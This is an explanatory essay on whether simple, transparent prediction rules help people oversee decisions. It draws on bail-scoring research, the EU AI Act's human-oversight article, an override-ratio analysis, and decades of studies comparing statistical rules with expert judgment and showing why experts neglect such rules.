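# Do simple, transparent models help people oversee decisions?

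## Transparent models, human oversight and the test that links them

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person monitors its output and steps in when something looks wrong. Judges do this with scores that estimate whether a defendant will come back to court, and radiologists do it with software that marks suspect regions on a scan. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system, and measures its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe.

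Many researchers and lawmakers assume that people oversee a system better when they understand it. Some conclude that designers should use models simple enough to read. Others would accept a complex model if it comes with a simplified explanation.

### A points score and a black box

Shortly after an arrest in the United States, for example, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial or set bail. Many defendants cannot pay bail and wait in jail. In *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) used 165,000 cases of nonviolent offences from a large city to build two kinds of model, one of which fits in a small table, to predict whether a released defendant would miss a court date.

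| Age | Points | Court dates missed before | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | none | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | 4 or more | 10 |

The user adds the points for a defendant's age and past missed court dates, and releases the defendant if the total is below 10.5. A 35-year-old who has missed one court date scores 8 and is released, while a 23-year-old with the same record scores 12 and faces bail. Jung and colleagues derived the points by fitting a standard regression on age and past missed dates, rescaling its coefficients so that the largest became 10, and rounding them to whole numbers.

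The other model was a random forest, which builds many decision trees from different samples of the data and combines their outputs. It had 1,000 trees and used 64 facts about the charges and the defendant. A judge would see its risk estimate, say 17%, but have no practical way to trace how the model produced it. The two models performed almost identically.

Both are statistical rules, fixed procedures that turn recorded facts about a case into a prediction. The points score is a **transparent model**, which a person can read and follow in full. The forest is a black-box model, whose output people can see but whose working is hidden or too complex to follow. A developer who wants to keep the forest and still help the judge understand it can attach a **post-hoc explanation**, an account of an output produced after the output itself, such as a note that the defendant's age and two missed court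 dates raised the estimate most. The developer can also fit a **surrogate model**, a simple model that imitates the forest's outputs, and let the judge read that. Jung and colleagues fitted the table above to what defendants did, not to what the forest predicted, so it is not a surrogate, though it looks like one.

Suppose the score recommends bail for the 23-year-old, but the judge learns that he missed his earlier court date because he was in hospital. She releases him. This is an **override**, a decision to depart from the model's recommendation. Accepting a wrong recommendation is **overreliance**, and rejecting a right one is **underreliance**. American judges face this choice with real points scores, such as those in the Public Safety Assessment. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) describes the assessment as including a six-level score for the risk of missing court,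 built from four risk factors.

### Prediction, acceptance and error-catching

The case for simple models usually combines three claims. The first is that simple rules predict well, often better than experts, and psychologists have been compiling evidence for this since the 1950s. The second is that people adopt a rule more readily when they can understand it. The third is that people who can see how a model works will notice more of its mistakes.

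Jung and colleagues write in their introduction that people are likely to adopt rules they can apply in their heads, that clarity brings trust, and that it exposes where a model needs improving. Their data, however, are only about prediction. No judge used the table, so the study cannot show whether judges would trust it or catch its errors.

Oversight depends on whether transparency helps people catch a model's errors. Transparency can make people more willing to accept a model without helping them do this, and acceptance can even make them less likely to catch errors. A judge who trusts the table because it is clear will follow it more often, including when it is wrong.

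There is a good argument that simple, transparent models help people oversee decisions. Anyone who reads the table can see that it counts missed court dates but not the reasons for them, so a judge who hears about the hospital stay knows that the score leaves it out. With the forest, she cannot tell whether any of the 64 inputs already reflects the stay, and if she corrects for it she may count it twice. Gaube and colleagues make a similar argument. They write that an overseer needs "the understanding to recognize when action is needed" as well as the power to act, and suggest that transparency may be a prerequisite for effective oversight.

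Although the table shows what the rule omits, it doesn't show whether the omission matters for this defendant or how often the rule is wrong. A judge might also find the rule sensible and stop looking. Only studies of people working with models can show whether that is the usual reaction.

### Article 14 and the policies Green surveyed

Lawmakers have not waited for the answer. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the regulation that grades duties by the risk an AI system poses, covers "high-risk" systems, a category that takes in many uses in hiring, credit and policing. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseers must be in a position, so far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

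- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor how it runs;
- stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, known as automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system.

Nothing on this list requires anyone to use a transparent model. A provider could arguably meet much of the duty on capacities and limitations with a clear manual and honestly reported error rates. But the article lists understanding and interpretation alongside the power to override as things an overseer needs.

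Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets the article's start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline lists late technical standards among the reasons for the delay. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, so providers still have no official standard for effective oversight.

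The same assumption appears in policy well beyond Europe. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made by a machine alone, as the EU's data-protection law does. Fourteen emphasize officials' discretion to depart from the tool, and the other seven require "meaningful" oversight. None of the seven defines the word precisely, but Green finds three components in them. The overseer must have the competence and authority to override the algorithm, must understand how it operates, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on it.

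Green argues that the evidence supports neither. He writes that people who are allowed to override a tool mostly do it badly, and that explanations and transparency do not help them and sometimes make things worse. For the second claim he cites, among other work, experiments in which people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. His verdict is sweeping, but he notes an exception. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline with the help of a risk score. The screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the score on their screen misstated the risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

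So some overseers can tell wrong outputs from right ones to some degree. Whether that is enough to improve decisions depends on how good the model is.

### The override test

Take a yes-or-no decision such as release or bail. Let the model be right with probability *a*. Let the person override right outputs with probability *p* and wrong outputs with probability *q*. With only two options, overriding a right output always produces a mistake, and overriding a wrong one always corrects it. The final decision is therefore right in two situations: the model was right and the person left it alone, or the model was wrong and the person stepped in. Adding them gives

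accuracy with oversight = *a*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *a*)*q*.

Without oversight, accuracy is *a*. The difference is (1 − *a*)*q* − *ap*, the errors corrected minus the errors introduced. For *p* above zero, this is positive exactly when

*q*/*p* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

The left side is the **override ratio**, which is how many times more likely a person is to override a wrong recommendation than a correct one. The right side is the odds that the model is correct.

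Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, and a judge overrides 5% of its right outputs and 30% of its wrong ones. Her override ratio is six, but her overrides still lower accuracy. In 1,000 cases, she wrongly changes 45 of the 900 right outputs and corrects 30 of the 100 wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%. To raise accuracy, she would need a ratio above nine, because the model produces nine right outputs for every wrong one.

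If her habits stay the same and only the model changes, the results look like this:

| Accuracy of the model alone | Override ratio needed | Accuracy with this judge |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 69% |
| 80% | 4 | 82% |
| 90% | 9 | 88.5% |
| 99% | 99 | 94.4% |

The better the model, the more discerning its overseer has to be. Green describes how agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than the staff, then ask the same staff to check the predictions.

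Equivalently, oversight raises accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are correct. Of the judge's 75 overrides, 30 (40%) were correct. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) uses a similar count in a setting with no human overseer, where a method replaces the answer that won a vote among AI outputs. It calls the two kinds of change "rescues" and "regressions".

In these terms, the claim about prediction concerns *a*. The claim about acceptance is that transparency lowers both *p* and *q*. Error-catching requires *q* to rise without a matching rise in *p*. An experiment that reports only how often people followed a model cannot distinguish acceptance from error-catching. Final accuracy alone can also mislead. If a clear model leads people to give up overrides that were mostly mistaken, accuracy rises even though people catch no more errors.

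The ratio also needs care, because it mixes sensitivity, which is how well a person tells the cases apart, with the criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before acting. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses signal detection theory to separate the two. In the theory's standard bell-curve model, if the same judge keeps the same sensitivity but becomes more reluctant to override, doing so for only 1% of right outputs, she will catch about 11% of the wrong ones. Her ratio rises above eleven, but accuracy reaches 90.2%, a tiny gain. If a supervisor instead presses her to disagree more, until she overrides 15% of right outputs, she will catch about 53% of the errors, and accuracy will drop to roughly 82%. This is a problem for some of the guidance Green surveyed, which treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the human review is empty.

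### Costs, contested outcomes and blame

Accuracy counts all errors equally, but in most real decisions some errors do more harm than others. If an uncorrected model error does *k* times as much harm as a mistaken override, the ratio needed shrinks to *a*/((1 − *a*)*k*). With a 90% model and *k* = 3, the threshold is three. The original judge's ratio of six is well above that, so her overrides reduce the total harm. In bail cases, the harm also depends on the direction of the error, since jailing someone who would have returned is different from releasing someone who will not. It therefore makes sense to calculate the threshold separately for recommendations to jail and recommendations to release.

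When a task has more than two options, a person who rejects a wrong answer may still choose another wrong one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results for 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, an override ratio of about 1.7. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they gave the right answer only 28.9% of the time. In such tasks, *q* has to be multiplied by the chance that the replacement is correct.

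The test also compares the pair with the model alone. Beating the model is not much of an achievement if the person would have done better unaided. Gaube and colleagues use the word "synergy" only when the pair outperforms both the person alone and the model alone.

Sometimes nobody can say whether an override was right. If a judge jails a defendant whom the model would have released, the court never learns whether he would have returned to court, so Jung and colleagues had to estimate such outcomes statistically. In other cases, people disagree about the standard for judging an override. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) imagines a hiring-software provider that defines fairness as minimum selection rates for minority groups, and asks whether an employer's overseer would be bound by that definition.

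Overall accuracy can also hide who is harmed by errors. Green cites evidence that judges often decide more harshly for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. He also worries about who gets blamed. An overseer can serve mainly to absorb responsibility, whatever her override ratio. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the companies behind the system and later the police chief blamed the investigators, although the department's leaders had chosen to use the software.

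*p* and *q* describe a person deciding one case at a time. Gaube and colleagues separate this real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which developers watch results across many cases and retrain or redesign the system. Systemic oversight changes *a* itself. A readable model might help a developer find a flaw in the rule even if it doesn't help a judge decide an individual case.

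## Why simple rules predict better than most experts

Whether a person can usefully correct a rule depends partly on which of them predicts better. Psychologists have compared experts with rules since the 1920s, and the experts have rarely predicted better.

### From a parole tally to 136 studies

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people paroled from Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each person, such as age, type of offence and number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable, giving each fact equal weight. Three prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. According to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996), the psychiatrists were slightly better than the tally at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. They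 also left many cases undecided, while the tally gave a prediction for everyone. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men with 16 or more favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts in her head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula or table combines them. In one, college counsellors predicted new students' grades from test scores, a personality inventory, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview. An equation that used only an aptitude score and the high-school record was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men. In another, psychiatrists predicted how 343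 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock. They chose the right one of five outcome categories for about 45% of the patients, while a 30-item scale was right for about 81%.

Meehl found only one study that favoured the clinicians, and a later critic showed that its statistics were inflated and the result was actually a tie. In 1989 he reviewed the field again in *Science* with Robyn Dawes and David Faust. By then there were nearly 100 studies, and they reached the same conclusion.

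Grove and Meehl summarize a later meta-analysis, led by Grove, that statistically pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The topics included medical diagnosis, job training, parole violation and bankruptcy. Grove's team counted a study as a win for either side only if the gap in accuracy was at least about as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct.

| Outcome | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
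| Rule clearly better | 64 | 47% |
| About equal | 64 | 47% |
| Expert clearly better | 8 | 6% |

In most of these studies the experts had more information than the formula used, and in none did they have less. Grove and Meehl found no pattern by field or profession in the eight exceptions, which they attribute to chance and to the experts' extra information. Experience and training made little difference to how well experts did against the formula.

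Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) did a similar analysis for mental-health practitioners. In the most rigorous studies, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than practitioners. Recht reports that, of the 48 results from those studies, 52% favoured the statistical method, 38% were about even and 10% favoured the practitioner.

Rules and experts tied in nearly half of Grove's studies, so "rules beat experts" is a little too strong. But the counts are still evidence against the common presumption that a trained person with more information about a case will normally do better than a formula.

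### A model of the clinician against the clinician

Experts might predict worse than simple rules because they weigh the facts badly, or because they weigh them differently from one day to the next. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, found a way to measure how much the inconsistency reduces their accuracy. He reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic. They saw only each patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted the psychologist's ratings from those scores. He built it without using the patients' diagnoses, so it reflected only the psychologist's own judgments.

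He then checked both against the diagnoses. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the formula was more accurate than the person it imitated. The gain was small, though. The average psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one, and the average formula reached 0.31. Goldberg attributes the gain to people getting bored, tired and distracted, which leads them to rate the same profile differently on different occasions. The formula keeps a psychologist's general policy and drops the random variation. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also cancels much of this variation, and these combined ratings reached 0.35 without any modelling.

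Psychologists call replacing a judge with a model of that judge "bootstrapping", which is different from the statistical method of the same name. In its one well-known failure, Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to pick which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time on average, and the models of them 72%. But when Goldberg rescaled some badly skewed financial ratios and rebuilt the models, 72% of the models beat the officers they were based on. More recently, Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann pooled bootstrapping studies and found that the method looks more successful after correcting for measurement error.

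In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes questioned whether models of experts work because they capture the experts' policies. If that were the reason, the experts' weights should predict better than arbitrary ones. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had tested this with "improper" linear models, whose weights nobody has optimized. They put all the inputs on a common scale and drew the weights at random, fixing only the direction, so that a higher test score, for instance, always raised the predicted grade. They also tried giving every input the same weight. The table shows how closely the predictions correlated with the true outcomes in five tasks.

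| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not reported |

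Random weights did about as well as the experts' own, and equal weights did better in all five tasks. Equal weights also beat regression in three of the four tasks where both results are available. Regression chooses the weights that best fit the past cases, but when there are few cases, it also fits chance patterns in them. Dawes says regression needs 15 or 20 cases per input to reliably beat equal weights on new cases.

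Exact weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same inputs tend to rank cases in much the same order. If two inputs, *X* and *Y*, are uncorrelated, the correlation between *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* is 0.80, even though each formula doubles a different input. When the inputs are positively correlated, as test scores and grades usually are, the correlation between the two sums is even higher.

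Experts are still needed to choose the inputs and to know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes thinks people are good at this but bad at combining the inputs. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw, and rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients survived, but a regression that combined the features they had coded did predict survival.

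### The lens-model equation

Psychologists use an equation to split an expert's accuracy into a part that a linear rule could reproduce and a part that it could not. It belongs to the "lens model", which treats a person as seeing the outcome only through a set of cues, such as test scores. Suppose a researcher fits two linear rules to the same cues, one to predict the outcomes and one to predict the expert's judgments. Then

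*r* = *G* · *R*ₛ · *R*ₑ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₛ²) · √(1 − *R*ₑ²)

where

- *r* is the expert's accuracy, the correlation between her judgments and the outcomes;
- *R*ₑ is the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear rule's predictions, and so the accuracy of that rule (*e* stands for environment);
- *R*ₛ is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the linear model of her, which falls when she is inconsistent or uses anything besides a weighted sum of the cues (*s* stands for subject);
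- *G* is the correlation between the predictions of the two rules, and equals 1 when the expert's weights amount to the same policy as the best ones;
- *C* is the correlation between what the two rules leave unexplained, that is, between the remainder of her judgments and the remainder of the outcomes.

Suppose an expert's weights are perfect (*G* = 1) but she applies them a little unevenly (*R*ₛ = 0.8), in a task where the best rule reaches *R*ₑ = 0.6. If *C* = 0, her accuracy is 1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, a fifth below the rule's 0.60 only because she is inconsistent. If *C* = 0.3, the second term is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.144, which raises her accuracy to 0.62, above the rule's. She matches the rule at *C* = 0.25.

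An expert's value as an overseer comes from the *C* term, because the rule already contains everything in the first term. *C* rises when she picks up patterns that a weighted sum misses, such as two symptoms that are dangerous only together. It also rises when she knows a relevant fact that the cues leave out. In the extreme, known as the broken-leg case, one such fact settles the matter. But moodiness also goes into the part of her judgment that the weighted sum leaves unexplained, and it lowers *C*, so an expert can have real insight and still show a low *C*.

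For Goldberg's typical psychologist, *G* was 0.68, *R*ₛ was 0.77, *R*ₑ was 0.46 and *C* was only 0.08. With the other values unchanged, the psychologist would have needed a *C* of about 0.38 to match the best linear rule. The low *C* is striking because psychologists at the time believed that reading an MMPI profile depended on complex patterns among the scores, which *C* would have picked up. But the psychologists in the study saw only the profile. A clinician who had met the patient might have known things that weren't in the 11 scores, and we can't tell from Goldberg's data how much that would have helped.

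Researchers have applied the equation well beyond psychiatry. *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008) pooled its statistics from 249 task environments.

### Select, regress and round

Someone building a rule today can do better than random weights and still keep the rule simple. *Simple rules to guide expert classifications* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2020), a later version of the bail study, describes a method that needs only ordinary statistical software.

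1. **Select.** Start with no inputs and add them one at a time, always taking the one that most improves the fit, until there are *k* of them.
2. **Regress.** Fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, to those inputs alone. A penalty called the lasso shrinks weak coefficients, some of them to zero.
3. **Round.** Choose the largest number of points allowed, *M*. Multiply each coefficient by *M*, divide it by the largest coefficient (ignoring signs), and round to a whole number.

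With *M* = 3, for example, coefficients of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.3 become 3, 2 and 1 points.

On the bail data the recipe first produced a rule with five inputs, including unstable housing, which was worth three points. Unstable housing may well predict missed court dates, but a rule that counts it could lead to worse outcomes for poorer defendants. After talking to experts in the prosecutor's office, Jung and colleagues kept only age and past missed dates. The "select" step was thus partly a human decision about what a court may fairly consider. Their final rule is even smaller than the ten-point table:

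| Age | Points | Court dates missed before | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 3 | none | 0 |
| 21–30 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 31–50 | 1 | 2 or more | 3 |
| 51 or over | 0 | | |

A court using the rule would release anyone who scores below 3.5. The judges in the data released 69% of defendants without bail, and 13.3% of all defendants later missed a court date. Jung and colleagues estimate that the rule would release 79%, so about a third fewer people would face bail, and that 13.0% of all defendants would miss court.

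The release rate can be counted directly, but the 13.0% depends on a model. Jung and colleagues used the actual outcome where a judge had done what the rule recommends, and a regression's estimate of what would have happened where the judge had not. The estimate could be wrong if judges set bail because of things they noticed in court that nobody recorded, which is *C* again. To test this, the researchers assumed a hidden trait that triples a defendant's odds of release and either triples the odds of missing court or cuts them to a third. The estimates typically moved by about one percentage point. A much stronger hidden trait could move them further, though judges with that much unrecorded information would presumably have done better than they did.

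The judges seem to show the same inconsistency Goldberg found, on a larger scale. Some released more than 90% of defendants and others only half. Judges usually released defendants who had missed no court dates, but for the rest, the chance of release had little to do with the estimated risk.

In other settings, simple rules can be less accurate than complex models. Jung and colleagues also tested the method on 21 public data sets, with tasks such as telling malignant from benign growths and good from bad credit risks. They measured accuracy as the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Rules with at most five inputs and weights between −3 and 3 averaged 87%, about the same as ordinary regression with all the inputs, while random forests averaged 92%.

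To explain why the loss is not larger, they treat simplification as random noise added to a fuller model's scores. If the scores follow bell curves, then

AUC of the simple rule = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC of the full model) / √(1 + γ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the full model's scores within each class. Across the 21 data sets γ averaged 0.22. At that level, a full model with an AUC of 90% loses only about two points. The full model in this calculation is a regression, however, so the formula does not cover what a forest gains from patterns that no weighted sum can express.

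### Where the advantage shrinks

Recht accepts the evidence for statistical rules but argues that the comparison with experts is set up to favor the rules. Meehl compared the two on questions with a short list of possible answers, using machine-readable data, and scored both on their average performance. Recht shows that under those conditions the best predictions are statistical almost by definition.

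If 20 of 100 defendants with identical recorded facts will miss court, someone who knows only those facts can't tell which 20. The best policy is to predict that all 100 will appear, which is right 80 times. An expert who predicts that 20 will miss court, choosing them on a hunch no better than chance, will be right only 68 times on average. The same holds for every other group of identical cases, so the best prediction depends only on the group's past rate and on how the predictions will be scored. Recht calls this "metrical determinism" because the choice of metric fixes the best action.

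The argument explains much of the rules' success, but not all of it. It assumes that the expert and the rule have the same facts, but in most of Grove's studies the experts had more information and still did not outperform the rules. It also shows only that some statistical rule must be best, which does not guarantee that the particular points score a judge uses will do well. Recht warns that rules become less accurate as populations change, and that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades though they lose their value within years. His more basic objection is that the average leaves out benefits that nobody scores but a doctor or judge may weigh, and that a person facing a decision cares more about their own case than about the average.

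Simple rules largely lose their advantage over experts in medical diagnosis. *Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies that tested a rule and doctors on the same patients, with 46 comparisons across 13 conditions. In 36 comparisons, the rule and the doctors missed similar shares of diagnoses, and in nine of those the rule also raised fewer false alarms. The rule missed more diagnoses in eight comparisons, and fewer false alarms made up for this in only two of them. In the remaining two comparisons, the rule missed fewer diagnoses but raised more false alarms.

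Sanders and colleagues think most of the differences between rules and doctors reflect how cautious each was. In one study of 8,138 patients with a suspected blood clot in the lung, a checklist called the PERC rule caught 96% of the clots, while doctors caught 71%. But the rule cleared only 24% of the patients, while doctors cleared 67%. Which is better depends on how much worse it is to miss a clot than to order an unnecessary scan.

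The studies are weak. Sanders and colleagues rated 27 of the 31 as having a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. The most common problem was that the people who settled the final diagnosis may have known the rule's result or the doctor's judgment. In most of the studies where researchers worked out the rule's result afterwards, they might have already known the diagnosis. That would favour the rule, so it cannot explain why the rules did not outperform the doctors. A more likely reason is that the doctors had examined the patients and could use signs that the rule leaves out. In 33 of the 46 comparisons, they had also recorded their findings in a structured way, sometimes including the rule's own items, which may have made their judgments more consistent.

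### Overseers who predict worse than the rule

In many of the fields that Meehl and Grove surveyed, the rule is more accurate than the professional asked to check it. If she overrides the rule whenever she disagrees, the decisions will be no more accurate than if she had made them alone.

Even so, she may be able to improve the rule. In the earlier example, the expert has *G* = 1 and *R*ₛ = 0.8, and the rule has an accuracy of 0.60. If someone could extract the part of her judgment that the cues do not explain and add it to the rule with the right weight, their combined accuracy would be √(*R*ₑ² + *C*²(1 − *R*ₑ²)).

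| *C* | Expert alone | Rule alone | Rule plus what only the expert adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

At *C* = 0.2 she predicts worse than the rule, but she could still improve its predictions if she adjusted them only when she had information the rule leaves out. Even then, the gains are modest. For Goldberg's typical psychologist, the same calculation suggests that such adjustments would raise the best rule's accuracy from 0.46 to just under 0.47.

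## Why experts use or ignore a rule they are given

A rule can help an expert only if she consults it, and many professionals don't. In 1987 Corey and Merenstein published an equation to help emergency doctors decide whether a patient has acute ischemic heart disease, in which too little blood reaches the heart muscle. Hospitals were admitting about 250,000 people without heart disease to coronary care units each year. The equation used four facts from the patient's history and three from an electrocardiogram, and it very accurately distinguished patients who had the disease from those who didn't. Sieck and Arkes (2005) report in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* that doctors had to use the equation during one part of the study, but when Corey and Merenstein then made it optional in the same emergency room, the doctors used it for 2.8% of patients.

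Sieck and Arkes give two similar cases. Ashton offered 91 auditors an equation that rated bonds from three financial ratios, and only two auditors used it consistently. Graham and colleagues asked emergency physicians in the United States about the Ottawa Ankle Rule, a short checklist for spotting ankle fractures. They found that 96% knew the rule, but only 31% said they used it always or most of the time.

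The experts could see how these rules worked. An auditor can read an equation with three ratios in a few seconds, and doctors can memorize the ankle checklist. The studies did not compare these rules with unreadable ones, so readability may have helped a little, but it does not guarantee that professionals will use a rule.

Experts may ignore a rule partly because they can't see its benefit in a single case. Suppose a rule is right for 87% of patients and a doctor for 74%. The doctor still can't tell whether today's patient is one for whom the rule is right and she is wrong, as Yates and colleagues point out in an example that Sieck and Arkes cite. Rules can also be a nuisance, because they may call for facts that a doctor would not normally collect, or add up findings that she thinks she should read as a pattern. An auditor may feel that rating bonds is his job, and that he would be neglecting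 it if he left it to a rule based on three ratios.

### Confidence and poor feedback

Experts may also neglect rules because they think they can do better. In *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) tested people with varying knowledge of baseball. According to Sieck and Arkes, participants took a quiz on the game's rules, then picked which of three players had won the Most Valuable Player award in each of 19 years. They saw each player's batting average, home runs, runs batted in and team position, and the researchers told them that always choosing the player from the highest-placed team would be right about 75% of the time.

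The participants who did badly on the quiz relied on this rule more and picked significantly more winners. Those who did well were more confident but less accurate. Knowledge can hurt here if it leads people to drop the rule. Suppose a fan drops it in a quarter of the years and picks one of the other two players, but chooses both the years and the players no better than chance. He is right 75% of the time when he follows the rule and 12.5% of the time when he doesn't, or about 59% overall.

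The baseball study doesn't prove that confidence was the cause, since people who know a lot about baseball may differ from others in more than their confidence. Sieck and Arkes therefore tried to change people's confidence directly. Their participants used five facts about a prospective juror to judge whether that person favoured physician-assisted suicide. Participants could also look at the output of an equation that was right 77% of the time. They rarely looked, did worse than the equation, and greatly overestimated their own accuracy.

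In the first experiment, the researchers told some of the 114 psychology students the correct answer after each case. This **outcome feedback** did not reduce their overconfidence. Feedback on calibration, which is how well people's confidence matches their accuracy, did not help at first either, but an enhanced version did in the third experiment. Participants became less overconfident, consulted the equation more and judged more accurately. This is fairly good evidence that overconfidence causes some of the neglect of the equation, though a doctor with twenty years in an emergency room may be harder to influence than someone new to a laboratory task.

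Learning the right answers may have done so little because the rule was right only three times in four. A person who follows such a rule perfectly is still wrong a quarter of the time, and may respond by abandoning the best available strategy. Feedback at work is usually worse. Bishop and Trout, in *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, describe a senior philosopher who trusts his job interviews because the colleagues he hired are good. He never learns how good the department would have been without interviews. They also cite a study of football gamblers, who talked about their losses more than their wins but explained the losses away as flukes. Bishop and Trout think that many experts accept that rules do better in the long run but still believe that the case in front of them is an exception.

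Telling people that a rule outperforms them does seem to make them use it more. Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues (2022), in *Education Increases Decision-rule Use*, report that Arkes and his co-authors found this in a task with simulated data, where nothing outside the rule was useful. Neumann's team used real data and a short video explaining why formulas predict people's performance better than unaided judgment does. Participants who watched it departed less from the rule. Their accuracy also rose, but that gain had disappeared a month later. The video made a general case for formulas rather than showing how a particular one works.

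Paying people for accuracy has had mixed results. In several older experiments, including one by Arkes and his co-authors, paid participants predicted less accurately than unpaid ones when a rule was available. The usual explanation is that money makes people try harder, which leads them to look for exceptions to the rule. Neumann and colleagues expected the same among participants who had not seen the video, but payment slightly increased the use of the rule.

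### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Experts can ignore a rule without being prejudiced against rules. The emergency doctors might have ignored a colleague's advice just as often. **Algorithm aversion** is the narrower tendency to reject an algorithm's advice when one would accept the same or worse advice from a person. To detect it, researchers have to compare how people respond to advice from each source.

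In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested how seeing an algorithm make forecasts affects people's willingness to rely on it. Before the main forecasting task, participants watched an algorithm, a person, both or neither make forecasts. They then chose whose future forecasts would determine their bonus. Those who had seen the algorithm's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it do better than the human forecaster. Participants lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

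Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then gave a final answer. The researchers measured how far people moved:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

Lay people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. The effect weakened when they chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly make forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

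These results are compatible because Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm fail, while Logg's got advice without a record of past errors. Many people may start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it quickly when they see mistakes. Trust also depends on the alternative, since someone can trust an algorithm more than a stranger but less than her own judgment.

The same person can even show appreciation and underreliance in one answer. Suppose a woman first estimates 100 and the advice is 140. She moves to 112 if she thinks the advice came from a person, a weight of 0.3, and to 120 if she thinks it came from an algorithm, a weight of 0.5. She favours the algorithm. But if her errors are typically twice as large as the algorithm's, and the two sets of errors are unbiased and independent, the weight that minimizes her expected squared error is

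*w* = σ²(own) / (σ²(own) + σ²(algorithm)) = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

Here σ² is the variance of each source's errors. She should have moved to 132.

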